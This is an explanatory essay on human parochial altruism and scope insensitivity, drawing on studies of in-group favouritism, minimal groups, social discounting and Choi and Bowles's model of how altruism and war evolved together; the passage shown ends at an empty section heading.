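# Parochial Altruism and Scope Insensitivity: Why Human Concern Is Narrow, and What That Suggests About AI

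## Two ways in which concern can be narrow

Human altruism has two well-known limits. People help members of their own group more than outsiders, and the help they offer grows far more slowly than the number of people who need it. Psychologists call the first limit in-group favouritism, which means giving more help, trust or cooperation to the in-group (the people someone classes as their own) than to the out-group (everyone else), with or without hostility to outsiders. Parochial altruism is stronger, combining a willingness to make personal sacrifices for the in-group with a readiness to harm the out-group. The weak response to numbers is called scope insensitivity, or scope neglect. All of these bear on a person's breadth of concern, meaning how many beings the person gives weight to when choosing, and how evenly. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*,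 a book on why charitable help so often achieves less than it could, treat partiality and scope neglect as separate obstacles, with good reason.

The limits are puzzling because human thought reaches so far. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) compares organisms by the largest goals each can pursue. A bacterium manages the sugar concentration around it. A dog has a wider area of concern, but probably cannot care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. Humans can have goals that cover the whole planet and extend past their own deaths (the paper also argues that care drives intelligence).

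Most human help nevertheless goes to a handful of people. Hammer and Prskawetz (2021), in *Quantifying the Role of the Family in the Intergenerational Transfer System*, estimated that Austrian parents in 2015 spent a third of their disposable income on their children and did up to four hours of unpaid work a day for them. All transfers within families, including the monetary value of unpaid work, came to 38% of primary income (roughly, what people earn from work and assets). According to undated slides from National Transfer Accounts, a research network that tracks resource flows between generations, private transfers within and between households in the United States equaled 26% of GDP. Official aid to poorer countries is much smaller. Preliminary data from the OECD (2026) show that the main donor governments gave 0.26% of their combined national income in 2025, down from 0.34% the year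 before.

Most US charitable giving also stays in the country. Giving USA's *Charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026) estimates that organisations working in international affairs received $33.02 billion, about 5% of the total. Schubert and Caviola put the share of US donations that goes abroad at around 10%. The figures can differ because the first covers donations to one type of charity, while the second covers all donations that go abroad.

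These figures don't measure caring directly. The family figures include transfers between partners, who may get much in return. Governments also give aid with their own security in mind, as the sums for Ukraine suggest. Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025 when the OECD includes money from EU institutions, which is more than donor countries gave directly to all the least developed countries. Even with a generous allowance for both problems, the gap between a quarter or more of income and a quarter of one percent is very large.

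### Who counts, and how many

Two quite different habits of mind could produce that gap. A stranger abroad might simply count for less than a neighbour. Or the stranger might count for just as much, while a million strangers weigh hardly more than one. A small formula keeps these apart:

value of helping a group = w × N^b

Here N is the number of people helped, w is the weight on each member of the group, and b is the sensitivity to numbers. The formula assumes that everyone helped gets the same benefit. For a single person, the value is w. When b = 1, helping twice as many people is worth twice as much. When b = 0.5, it takes four times as many people to double the value, and when b = 0, saving ten thousand people is worth no more than saving one. If b is negative, value falls as the number of people rises, which is one way to describe compassion fade, a drop in feeling or helping as the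 number of victims grows.

The N^b part comes from psychophysics, the study of how sensation depends on physical stimuli. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, start from the finding of the psychologist S. S. Stevens that perceived magnitude grows as a power of actual magnitude. In some studies of brightness the exponent is 0.5, so that a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. They suspected that people respond to lives in a similar way, and thought this a mistake. Their own standard is that "a life is a life": saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100 in the same circumstances, which amounts to b = 1. (Estimates of b itself vary a good deal with how researchers put the question.)

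The two limits interact, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone gives compatriots a weight of 1 and foreigners a weight of 0.5, with b = 0.5. Helping 100 foreigners is then worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as helping 25 compatriots (√25 = 5). With b = 1, it would be worth the same as helping 50 compatriots.

The weight on foreigners is the same in both cases, but the rate of exchange has halved. If compatriots have a weight of 1 and foreigners a weight of w, N foreigners are worth N × w^(1/b) compatriots, so a low b magnifies any existing partiality. At b = 0.25, the 100 foreigners would be worth about six compatriots. A donor who gives to a small domestic disaster rather than a large foreign one may therefore have only a mild preference for compatriots, combined with a weak response to numbers.

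When b is below 1, the value the formula gives also depends on how people are grouped. Helping 100 compatriots is worth 10 if they are counted as one group, but 20 if they are counted as four villages of 25. Someone whose choices fit the formula could therefore value identical help differently depending on how a charity describes it.

Economists have a close relative of w. Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025), in *Universalism*, drew on a survey of about 64,000 people in 60 countries. Respondents said how they would divide a hypothetical $1,000 between a random compatriot and a random person from anywhere in the world, both with the same standard of living. In the model behind the survey, a person's utility is

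U = u(own consumption) + Σ α × u(each other person's consumption)

where u has diminishing returns and α, the altruism weight, depends on who the other person is. If u is logarithmic, the best split gives each recipient a share in proportion to their weight. On average across countries the global stranger got 37.5%, against 62.5% for the compatriot. That makes the foreigner's weight 0.6 of the compatriot's.

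The 0.6 is only a rough guide. A different curve for u would give a different ratio, and the average hides large differences between people. Across all the survey's questions, which also set family, friends and others against strangers, half of the decisions were equal splits and 15% gave everything to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues also reversed the answers of 6.8% of respondents, whose allocations seemed to have been recorded the wrong way round, though most of their analyses gave very similar results with the raw data. The design isolates w well because it sets one person against one person, so b has no effect.

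Nationality is only one of the things w can depend on. Schubert and Caviola write that most people also prefer the near to the far in time and species, favouring the living over future generations and humans over other animals.

### Representing, judging, feeling, acting

People often confuse four meanings of "concern": being able to mentally represent distant others, judging that they matter, feeling for them, and giving something up to help them.

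Representation is the least demanding. To represent a distant stranger is to have some idea of the person and their situation. Doctor and colleagues similarly distinguish between the states an agent can physically bring about and the states it cares about. They call the region of space and time that contains the cared-for states its "care light cone", by analogy with the cones physicists use to mark which events can influence which. A person can care about things too remote to affect, and can have the power to change things they do not care about. The edge of a care light cone shows how far concern extends but does not show how it is weighted inside, so two people with equally vast cones could have very different values of w and b.

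People can also fail to think about something they are able to represent. Schubert and Caviola, working with Nadira Faber, asked people to compare three outcomes: nobody dies, a catastrophe kills nearly everyone, or it kills everyone. In two online studies, around 80% thought the step from no deaths to nearly everyone dying was worse than the step from there to extinction. When the researchers told other participants to remember the long-term consequences, 50% in one study and 39% in the other thought the step to extinction, which removes all future generations, was worse. It seems that many of the original respondents had not been thinking about the future.

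A person's moral opinion about how much others matter can itself be partial. Cappelen and colleagues tested this by asking half of their respondents to make the split they considered morally right. With this wording, the average share for the closer person across all the questions was only 0.6 percentage points below the baseline of 63.4%. This suggests that many respondents believe the unequal split is right, and that most of the favouritism in the survey does not come from people giving strangers less than they think they should. Schubert and Caviola similarly conclude that people often think it right to put their own community first when giving to charity, and can think badly of those who don't.

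A person may know that a thousand deaths are worse than one and still not feel a thousand times worse. Slovic (2023; first published in 2007) observes in *If I look at the mass I will never act* that most people will make great efforts to rescue an individual whose plight comes to their attention, but often become numbly indifferent to someone who is "one of many" in a larger problem.

Acting on concern for others means giving something up. The survey respondents in *Universalism* could not keep any of the money, so their answers show how they weigh two other people against each other, but not what they would give up for either. Someone who splits every sum equally may never give anything of their own. The measure does have a modest link to reported behaviour. Splitting the money equally, rather than giving the stranger nothing, was associated with a chance of reporting having helped a stranger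 in the past month that was six percentage points higher.

People may also fail to act on what they know about effectiveness. Schubert and Caviola report a study in which participants said how they would distribute $100 between a highly effective charity and an average one. Without further information, 37% gave everything to the more effective charity. Among those who learned that experts thought it 100 times more effective, the share rose to 56%, but the other 44% still split the money.

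### How researchers measure concern

Much of the evidence comes from games. In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Because the recipient cannot retaliate or return the favour, the gift is a fairly clear sign of how the giver weighs the recipient's interests against their own. The $1,000 question is a "disinterested" version, in which the dictator divides the money between two other people.

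In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time. Suppose each has $10 and can either keep it or give it to the other player, and the experimenter doubles any money given. If both give, each ends with $20, and if both keep, each ends with $10. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player has $30. Keeping always leaves a player $10 better off, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate by giving than if they both keep. A player who cooperates more with insiders may care more about them, or may only trust them more to cooperate in return.

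Researchers often study how people respond to numbers by asking about willingness to pay, the most a person would give for some benefit. In a study by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch that Schubert and Caviola describe, some participants said what they would pay to clean up polluted lakes in one region of Ontario, and others said what they would pay to clean up all the polluted lakes in the province. The two groups named similar amounts. Each participant saw only one version, a design known as separate evaluation, and so had nothing to compare it with. People respond more to scale in joint evaluation, where they see the options side by side.

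Some experiments use real money and others only ask people what they would do. People can easily be generous with money they will never have to pay, so hypothetical donations are a doubtful guide to how much people give. They may be a better guide to differences between groups, if people exaggerate about equally for each. Cappelen and colleagues cite a large meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu that found no difference in in-group favouritism in cooperation between real and hypothetical stakes.

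Researchers usually compare results across experiments using d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If one group gives $2.50 on average and another $2.00, and the standard deviation is $2.50, then d = 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a d of 0.2, a random member of the more generous group gives more than a random member of the other about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. Some papers instead report a correlation, r, which is about half of d when the effect is small and the groups are equal in size.

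A meta-analysis pools the effects from many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. Its result is only as reliable as the studies it includes, and the main danger is publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results. Suppose the true effect is d = 0.2 and every study has 30 people in each group. Chance variation is then so large that a study needs an observed d of about 0.5 to be statistically significant. Roughly one study in nine will reach that threshold by chance. If journals publish only those studies, each will overstate the effect at least two and a half times, and so will their average. Statisticians can correct for this, but the corrections depend on assumptions about which results went unpublished.

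A preregistered replication is a more direct check. Researchers write down their hypothesis, sample size and analysis in advance, then run the original study again, usually with far more people. With 900 people in each group, an effect of 0.1 would be significant. A null result on that scale means that any effect under the new conditions is probably very small, though the original effect may still have been real, because people and circumstances differ. Results can also vary with the population. Cappelen and colleagues predicted, based on earlier Western samples, that people with a college degree would treat strangers and insiders more equally than people without one. They registered this prediction before they had access to their data. It held in rich Western countries, but in low- and middle-income countries graduates tended to favour insiders more than non-graduates did.

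## Favouring members of one's own group

People may favour their own group because they know its members better, owe them favours, or share interests or enemies with them. Around 1970 the social psychologist Henri Tajfel tested whether any favouritism would remain without these reasons. He used what psychologists now call minimal groups, which are created in the laboratory by an arbitrary label and have no history or shared interest.

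### Tajfel's minimal groups

According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first experiment took place in Bristol with 64 schoolboys aged 14 and 15, who were in the same school year and already knew each other to some extent. The boys came in groups of eight and estimated how many dots they had seen on a screen. The experimenters then privately told each boy which group he was in, for example the "overestimators" or "underestimators", but they had assigned these labels at random. Neeson's *Two Key Studies of Prejudice & Discrimination* outlines a second experiment, with 48 boys, in which the pretext was a preference for paintings by Klee or Kandinsky.

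Each boy then worked through a series of payoff matrices, examples of which appear in an open textbook from Lumen Learning. Each matrix was a row of paired numbers, and the boy chose one pair to set the rewards for two other boys, one number for each. He knew the recipients only by code number and group. Sometimes both were from his own group, sometimes both were from the other group, and sometimes there was one from each. The boys believed that these choices would determine how much everyone earned.

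The mixed matrices put different aims in conflict. Suppose the options run in thirteen steps from 7 points for the insider and 1 for the outsider, through 13 each, up to 19 for the insider and 25 for the outsider. A boy who wants to get as much money as possible out of the experimenters should choose 19 and 25, which gives the largest total. A boy who wants the most for his own group should choose the same option, since an insider cannot get more than 19. A boy who likes equality will choose 13 each. The only reason to give the insider fewer than 13 is to put him ahead of the outsider. At 12 and 11 he leads by one point but gets seven fewer than he could have, and at 7 and 1 he has the largest possible lead but gets his smallest reward.

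A single choice is hard to interpret, because a boy may just like the middle of the row. The experimenter therefore presents the same numbers again with the groups swapped, so that the pair at the far end is now 25 for the insider and 19 for the outsider. That pair gives the largest total, the most for the in-group and the biggest lead. Someone who cares only about totals, or only about the in-group's earnings, will choose the far end both times. If a boy chooses nearer the low end in one version than in the other, the distance between his two choices measures how much being ahead attracts him. Ramsey, in *Group bias and discrimination*, describes three of these "pull" scores, each comparing a discriminatory strategy with a more generous one.

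In 1971 Tajfel, Billig, Bundy and Claude Flament reported that joint profit had no significant effect on how the boys divided the money. Profit for the boys' own group did have an effect, but the clearest influence was the gap between the groups' profits, which the boys tried to widen in their own group's favour even when it meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel had already concluded in *Experiments in Intergroup Discrimination* (1970), a *Scientific American* article, that dividing people into groups seems to be enough to trigger discrimination.

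Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, also call fairness an influential strategy, which suggests that many choices were a compromise between equality and the in-group's advantage. They answer the objection that boys who supposedly liked the same painter may have favoured people similar to themselves, rather than members of their group. When Billig and Tajfel openly assigned participants to groups at random, the participants still favoured their own group.

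The other objection is that participants did what they thought the experimenters wanted. Given little except two group labels, a boy could reasonably conclude that he was supposed to use them. Tajfel and Turner reply that participants' reports after the sessions showed no shared idea of how to behave, and that very few participants had any idea of the hypothesis. They add that the labels could just as well have prompted the groups to cooperate to take as much money as possible from the experimenters. This doesn't settle the matter, since people can follow a cue without being able to describe it afterwards, but objectors still have to explain why a hint of groups makes people compete so readily.

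Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, in *Minimal Group Effect*, judge favouritism towards minimal groups to be a relatively reliable effect, although most participants have been white, middle-class university students from richer countries. They draw on a meta-analysis by Pechar and Kranton, in which people discriminated more when they thought they had chosen their group or shared a common fate with it, and less when the researchers had emphasised equality. There is now better evidence from elsewhere. Rahal and Spuntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, used webcams to track participants' eyes as they made their choices. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues report that the favouritism appeared in all 20 countries, but its strength varied.

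### Identity or expected repayment

Tajfel and Turner explain this favouritism with social identity theory. People base their self-image partly on the groups they belong to, and they want that image to be positive. A group's standing is relative to other groups, so people try to put their own group ahead on whatever measure is available. In Tajfel's laboratory, the only measure was money. That would explain why the boys gave up points for their own group to get a lead over the other.

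If the theory is right, people should be more biased when the comparison matters to them. Turner tested this with 144 male students, who discussed an issue in groups of three, supposedly to assess their verbal intelligence. When rating the groups' work, arts students, who believed that verbal intelligence was important for them, favoured their own group more than science students did. In another of Turner's experiments, participants divided rewards between themselves and an anonymous person, and kept relatively less when that person was in their own group. The theory's claim about self-esteem is harder to test because, as Lemyre and Smith (1985) note in *Intergroup Discrimination and Self-Esteem in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, other parts of the procedure could also affect self-esteem, such as the sorting itself or the chance to do a meaningful task.

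The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi and his colleagues developed a rival account, bounded generalized reciprocity. People need help from others, and they can get it from anyone in the group who knows them to be cooperative, not only from those they have helped, which is why the reciprocity is "generalized". It is "bounded" because it stops at the edge of the group. People who live this way have good reasons to treat insiders well, since they expect insiders to cooperate in turn and want to keep a good reputation and avoid exclusion. A group label, even a trivial one, may be enough to make them behave as if these conditions held.

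Reciprocity could still explain the favouritism in Tajfel's experiments, even though the boys were anonymous and could not repay one another. Each boy's own reward depended on other boys' choices, so he may have assumed that his group would look after him and felt that he should do the same.

The two accounts lead to different predictions when the partner does not know which group the giver belongs to. Suppose Anna and Ben are both in the Klee group. In the common-knowledge condition, each knows the other's group and knows that the other knows. In the unilateral condition, Anna knows that Ben is an insider, but Ben does not know Anna's group. If Anna favours Ben because the Klee group is part of who she is, she should favour him equally in both conditions. If she favours him because insiders cooperate with each other, she no longer has that reason in the unilateral condition, since Ben cannot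 recognise her as an insider.

*In-group favoritism in cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) pooled 212 experiments and found that people cooperated more with insiders (d = 0.32). The results mostly support Yamagishi's account. The effect was larger in social dilemmas like the prisoner's dilemma (d = 0.42) than in games like the dictator game (d = 0.19), where the recipient can do nothing in return. People also favoured insiders more when both sides knew about the shared membership.

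*Group membership, team preferences and expectations* reports an experiment in which participants played a prisoner's dilemma with more than two possible moves. Group identity raised cooperation consistently only when both players' membership was common knowledge, and the effect was erratic when only one player knew. One of the three methods used to create groups produced no group identity, so an arbitrary label does not always create one.

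Expectations about cooperation can also change whom people favour. *Prosociality as a foundation for intergroup conflict* (De Dreu, Fariña and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment by Misch, Paulus and Dunham with children and adults in the United States and Germany. When participants expected to cooperate with the other group instead of their own, their bias towards their own minimal group fell and could disappear. De Dreu and colleagues add that how strongly people identify with a group often does not predict how much they favour it in social dilemmas. They see identification as a result of parochial cooperation, not its cause.

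Expected repayment still can't explain the whole bias, because dictators favour insiders slightly (an effect of 0.19) even though they have nothing to gain from an insider's goodwill. However, a habit from ordinary life, where people do return favours, might carry over into the laboratory. Dunham (2018), in *Mere Membership*, reviews evidence that many in-group biases appear early in childhood from membership alone, without much social learning, and concludes that humans have a strong predisposition to favour the in-group. That conclusion fits either theory, since children could be predisposed to value their group for its own sake or to treat a shared label as a sign of who their future partners will be. Misch, Paulus and Dunham interpret their own results in the second way.

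Some apparent favouritism may have little to do with groups. People do not know exactly how much a given payment will benefit someone else. In *The Role of Interpersonal Uncertainty in Prosocial Behavior*, Chakraborty and Henkel (2025) removed the social consequences of a decision but kept the uncertainty about benefits, and people made strikingly similar choices to those in ordinary allocation tasks. People are presumably less sure how much outsiders will benefit, so they may give outsiders less out of caution. If so, experiments will understate how much they value outsiders' welfare.

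### Favouring compatriots

Even minimal groups produce favouritism, but nations are the groups that matter for foreign aid and most global problems. In December 2018, Romano, Sutter and colleagues ran the same online experiment with 18,411 people across 42 nations (*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, 2021). Each participant made 12 decisions in a prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner and without learning the result. They had 10 units of money, each worth two and a half minutes of average pay in their country, and could give any number to the partner, who would receive double. The partner was a compatriot, someone from one of 16 other countries, or a person of unknown nationality.

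People gave away about 41% of their money on average, and gave more to compatriots than to the other partners (d = 0.22). The difference was small, but it ran in the same direction in all 42 countries and was statistically significant in 39. The estimates range from 0.05 in Peru to 0.44 in Venezuela, with 0.17 in the UK, 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China. Some of that spread must be due to chance, because most countries had only about 400 participants.

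Romano and colleagues tested several theories about why some nations would be more parochial than others. None of their measures, including the rule of law, religiosity, the historical burden of disease and how easily people form new relationships, predicted the differences. Individuals within a country varied about ten times as much as the countries did. Women and people with more education showed slightly less favouritism. How much people gave to partners, wherever they came from, differed much more between countries than favouritism did.

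Most of the money was imaginary, but in Brazil, India and Poland the researchers randomly chose some participants to play for real money. These participants favoured compatriots about as much as the others did.

One result goes against bounded generalized reciprocity. For half of the decisions, participants expected their choices to appear online under a pseudonym, and for the other half they expected privacy. If people favour insiders to protect their reputation among them, favouritism should appear only in the public decisions. People gave more to everyone in public, but the gap between compatriots and others was about the same. A pseudonym on a website may affect reputation too weakly to test the idea fully. Participants also expected compatriots to give more, and that expectation was correlated with favouritism, so the results support the part of Yamagishi's theory about what people expect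 from insiders more than the part about reputation.

The uniformity across nations may not hold for every kind of group or task. Romano and colleagues note that earlier studies of less industrialised societies found larger differences, though those studies often used allocation tasks instead of the prisoner's dilemma. People also treat some foreigners better than others. The University of Cologne describes a study of 25 nations, published in November 2025, in which participants were more generous to people from countries with a similar culture or similar national stereotypes.

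### Giving to children at home and abroad

A partner in a game is not in need, so favouritism might vanish when people think about charity. Baron and Szymanska (2011) tested this in a set of studies on why people give inefficiently, with about 273 participants in total. In *Factors impacting effective altruism*, Chan and Feldman (2025) repeated the work with 1,403 Americans. Their paper was a registered report, which means reviewers assessed the plan before the researchers collected data.

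In one version, participants divided an imaginary donation between a charity for children in their own country and one for children around the world, knowing that the children were equally needy. On average they gave about 61% to children in their own country. The share was between 62% and 65% in another study, which also named India, Africa or Latin America as the alternative. Across all nine versions of the question, the preference for the in-group was d = 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). The original chapter gave no effect size for this result, so the replication confirms its direction but can't show whether the first estimate was too high.

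The 0.52 for charity is more than twice the figure for the prisoner's dilemma, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 0.52 measures how far the average answer lies from an equal split, in standard deviations, whereas Romano and colleagues compared the amounts people gave to different partners. The donors also saw both charities together and divided a fixed sum, so every dollar for one came from the other. The $1,000 question in the survey by Cappelen and colleagues is a better comparison. Under the same logarithmic model, Chan and Feldman's 61% gives a foreign child a weight of about 0.63, compared with 0.6 for the global stranger in the survey.

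Another version rules out some innocent explanations for favouring compatriots. The children at home lived in a distant part of the country and had the same disease as the children abroad, the charities were equally efficient, and the participant knew none of the children. Chan and Feldman asked participants for the right allocation, "ignoring your own feelings". On average, participants still favoured their own country, whether the other children lived in India, Eastern Europe, China or Africa. As in the survey, many people seem to regard a preference for compatriots as correct.

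### How generosity falls with social distance

A single line between insiders and outsiders leaves out a good deal, because people also care unequally about the members of their own group. Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, measured this by finding out how much money a person would forgo so that someone else could have $75. In this kind of study, each recipient has a position N on a scale of social distance, where 1 is the person closest to the participant, such as a spouse or child, and 100 is a stranger. (This N is a position on a scale, not a number of people helped.) The amounts followed a hyperbola:

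v = V / (1 + kN)

Here v is what the participant would give up for the person at position N, V is the value at zero distance, and k measures how steeply generosity falls.

*What Makes You Generous?* gives separate values of V and k for Chinese participants who grew up in the countryside and in cities. For the rural group, V was 132.0 and k was 0.0439, so the formula gives 132.0 / (1 + 0.0439 × 20), or about 70, for the person at position 20. The urban group started higher (V = 144.2) but had a steeper curve (k = 0.0741).

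| Social distance (N) | Amount forgone, rural upbringing | Amount forgone, urban upbringing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 | 134 |
| 10 | 92 | 83 |
| 20 | 70 | 58 |
| 50 | 41 | 31 |
| 100 | 24 | 17 |

Most of the fall happens early. The rural curve loses 56 units between the 1st and 20th positions but only 17 between the 50th and 100th. It reaches half of V at N = 1/k, or roughly position 23. An exponential curve that halved at the same point would leave a stranger with about 6 units instead of 24. *Quantitative Cross-Cultural Similarities and Differences in Social Discounting for Gains and Losses* recounts that Jones and Rachlin compared the two shapes and found that the hyperbola fitted better. People therefore still give strangers some weight, and they give a very distant person only slightly less than a fairly distant one.

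The value of k depends on how researchers calculate it. *Social Discounting under Risk* gives 0.0436 for its ordinary condition, almost the same as the rural figure, but both values come from curves fitted to a group's average choices. When the researchers in the Chinese study fitted a curve to each person separately, the average k was 0.11 for the rural group and 0.19 for the urban group. At 0.11, a stranger gets about 8% of V instead of 19%. People also differ widely in how much they value the welfare of distant people. According to *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, those who have made extraordinary sacrifices for others value it more than ordinary participants do.

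Even a weight of 8% per stranger adds up to a lot across billions of strangers. Anyone who added up the weights this way would probably send most of their money to whoever needed it most. Hardly anyone does, which suggests that people respond weakly to the number of people in need, unless they give a poor person on another continent much less weight than the person at position 100 in these experiments.

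The curve may also apply only to money. If k is positive, the formula can never give another person more weight than oneself. Yet *Social discounting of pain* cites experiments in which participants accepted pain to spare an anonymous person they would never meet again, and paid more to relieve another participant's pain than similar pain of their own.

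## Whether helping insiders goes with harming outsiders

Someone who gives a compatriot 62 cents of a dollar and a foreigner the other 38 favours the compatriot without harming anyone. Parochial altruism also includes a willingness to harm outsiders. Some evolutionary theorists think the two tendencies arose together, because groups whose members would make sacrifices for each other and attack their neighbours did better in war. The idea goes back to Charles Darwin, and *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Choi and Bowles, 2007) gave it its best-known mathematical form. The theory could be wrong about prehistory even if people today are both generous to insiders and hostile to outsiders, so the history and the psychology need separate tests.

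### How generosity and hostility could evolve together

Altruists give up something of their own to benefit others. Hostile people lose the chance to trade with other groups and may die fighting them. People with neither trait should leave more children, so it is hard to explain how either trait survived. Choi and Bowles simulated foragers who inherit two traits. Each forager is either altruistic or not, and either parochial (hostile to other groups) or tolerant, which makes four types.

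| Type | Behaviour | Payoff in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| Parochial altruist | Contributes to the group, shuns outsiders, fights | bA − c |
| Tolerant altruist | Contributes to the group, trades with outsiders | bA − c + gT |
| Parochial non-altruist | Contributes nothing, shuns outsiders, won't fight | bA |
| Tolerant non-altruist | Contributes nothing, trades with outsiders | bA + gT |

Here A is the share of altruists in a person's own group, and T is the number of tolerant people in the group it meets. In the main simulations, a group has 26 adults. An altruist gives up c = 0.01 to produce a benefit of b = 0.02, which all 26 share equally. The altruist gets back less than 0.001, so loses about 0.009, while the group as a whole gains 0.01. A tolerant person gains g = 0.001 from every tolerant person in the other group, so meeting 20 of them brings 0.02. In peacetime, tolerant non-altruists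 therefore always do best.

Every generation, each group meets another. The probability that the meeting turns hostile is 1 minus the product of the shares of tolerant members in the two groups. If both groups are 80% tolerant, that is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36%. Hostility ends trade for everyone and may lead to war. Only parochial altruists fight, because non-altruists won't risk their lives for the group. The probability that a hostile meeting becomes a war equals the difference between the groups' shares of parochial altruists, since Choi and Bowles assume that evenly matched groups avoid fighting.

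Suppose 18 of the 26 adults in one group are parochial altruists, and 13 of the 26 in the other. A hostile meeting then has a 5 in 26 chance of becoming a war, or about 19%. War kills 14% of the fighters on each side, or two or three of the 18 and about two of the 13. The weaker side can draw but can't win. If it loses, it also loses a share of its survivors equal to 2.5 times the difference between the two groups' shares of parochial altruists. Here that is 48%, or about 12 people. The winners' children then fill the empty places in both groups, about 16 out of 52. Their parents are chosen at random from the surviving winners, so those who didn't fight benefit too.

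In Choi and Bowles's model, altruism and parochialism can spread only together. Because group size is fixed, a generous group can grow only by conquest, and tolerant altruists never fight. Parochial non-altruists don't fight either, and they give up trade. Only people with both traits win territory. Choi and Bowles also made it harder for altruism to spread by leaving out another route, the extra emigrants that a successful group might send out.

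They simulated 20 of these groups, with a quarter of the people moving to a new group each generation. The population spent most of its time near one of two states, one peaceful and one warlike. Near the peaceful state, about 15% of people were altruists, about 15% were parochial, and 4% were both. 24% of meetings were hostile. Near the warlike state, about 85% of people had each trait. Parochial altruists made up two-thirds of the population on average, and three-quarters of meetings were hostile. The population could switch from the peaceful state to the warlike one in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

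A parochial altruist would usually have more children by becoming tolerant or selfish, even after accounting for the greater risk that the group would lose a war. Parochial altruists persist because evenly matched groups avoid war, so wars tend to be between groups with many parochial altruists and groups with few. Everyone on the winning side benefits, and most of them are parochial altruists. Wars were most common when parochial altruists made up 40 to 70% of the population. Above that, most groups were too evenly matched to fight.

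### Direct benefits, kinship and the deadliness of ancient war

Rusch (2014), in *The Evolutionary Interplay of Intergroup Conflict and Altruism in Humans*, warns of two pitfalls in interpreting models like this one. Fighters may benefit directly from victory, and if they gain more than they risk, self-interest is enough to explain why they fight. The model's assumptions about how and how often groups fight may also make the members of a group closely related. After a conquest, the children of one group take over another group's land, so after several wars many neighbours will share ancestors. Helping neighbours would then mean helping relatives, which biologists can explain without war.

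Choi and Bowles had partly answered both points in advance. In their simulations, a fighter's extra risk of death far outweighed the direct benefit. At most points, a person who became a parochial altruist would have lost more than what they contributed to the group. Choi and Bowles also ruled out preferential association with close kin, because the groups are quite large, people mate at random within them, and a quarter of people move each generation.

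Choi and Bowles's answer on direct benefits is convincing, at least for the settings they used. Their answer on kinship is weaker, because random mating stops people from favouring their closest relatives within the group, but the group as a whole can still become more genetically alike than the wider population. Larger groups and more migration each made parochial altruists rarer in the simulations. Choi and Bowles attribute this to smaller differences between groups, but a theory based on relatedness would predict the same result. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* adds that war affects who mates with whom, and so may change how closely people are related.

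Choi and Bowles's results don't depend on an implausible number of war deaths. In the warlike state, 3.6% of their simulated population died in war each generation. This is less than a third of the estimate for early humans that they take from *Group Competition, Reproductive Leveling, and the Evolution of Human Altruism* (Bowles, 2006), which draws on archaeology and studies of hunter-gatherers.

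The distribution of those deaths matters as much as the total. Under the main settings, a group that loses to one whose share of fighters is 40 percentage points higher loses every remaining member, since 2.5 × 0.4 = 1. Choi and Bowles think that most hostile contact in prehistory was intermittent, with occasional casualties, and closer to the border conflicts of chimpanzees than to modern war. Many small raids could kill as many people without one group replacing another. Choi and Bowles partly address this with an alternative version of the model, in which the winners killed fewer of the losers and had children with the survivors. Parochial altruism spread even more readily in that version, because the fighters were the ones who became parents.

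Later work has mostly cast doubt on the evolutionary story. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, accept that it is logically consistent but call the evidence for its assumptions mixed, citing Fry and Söderberg's work on lethal aggression in mobile forager bands as one reason. The definition of war also matters, because one that requires central leadership or a high death rate excludes most raids between small bands. Dyble reported in 2021 that whether altruism evolves through war depends heavily on population structure and on how many fighters and civilians die.

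*Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) says that most scholars now find the genetic interpretation of such models implausible. Rusch is a co-author, so this judgment comes partly from a critic. Altruism may not be necessary to explain war. *A model for warfare in stratified small-scale societies* reproduces broad patterns in the archaeological and ethnographic record while assuming that people pursue only their own reproductive interests.

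A cultural version of the theory is easier to defend. People can learn to be generous or hostile within a lifetime or a few generations, so this version requires neither genes for these traits nor wars of extermination. Choi and Bowles conceded that nobody had shown that the genes in their model exist. They thought any conclusions about present-day behaviour would have to account for cultural learning, because teaching and experience can redirect or override human parochialism.

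### Punishing people who wrong insiders

Choi and Bowles's present-day example of parochial altruism is an experiment with indigenous groups in Papua New Guinea, published by Bernhard, Fischbacher and Fehr in 2006. One person had money and could share it with a second. A third person, who had no stake in the outcome, could then pay to punish the first for being ungenerous. Each unit the third person spent took three units from the first. The three did not all have to come from the same group, so the researchers could see whose membership mattered.

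Observers protected victims from their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the offender came from. Choi and Bowles add that observers were harder on outsiders who had treated an insider badly than on insiders who had done the same. Offenders seem to have anticipated some of this bias. They expected leniency from observers in their own group, and they broke the sharing norm more often when the observer was from that group.

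An observer who pays to punish an outsider on an insider's behalf is a parochial altruist by Choi and Bowles's definition, because the observer gives something up and the observer's group ends up relatively better off. But the observers also defended insiders against other insiders, and they acted only after someone had been ungenerous. Anger at how people they cared about were treated would explain much of this without any general wish to hurt outsiders. Group membership also affects rewards. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* describes an experiment by Chen and Li in which participants were 19% more likely to reward an insider than an outsider for good behaviour.

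### Helping insiders when harm is optional

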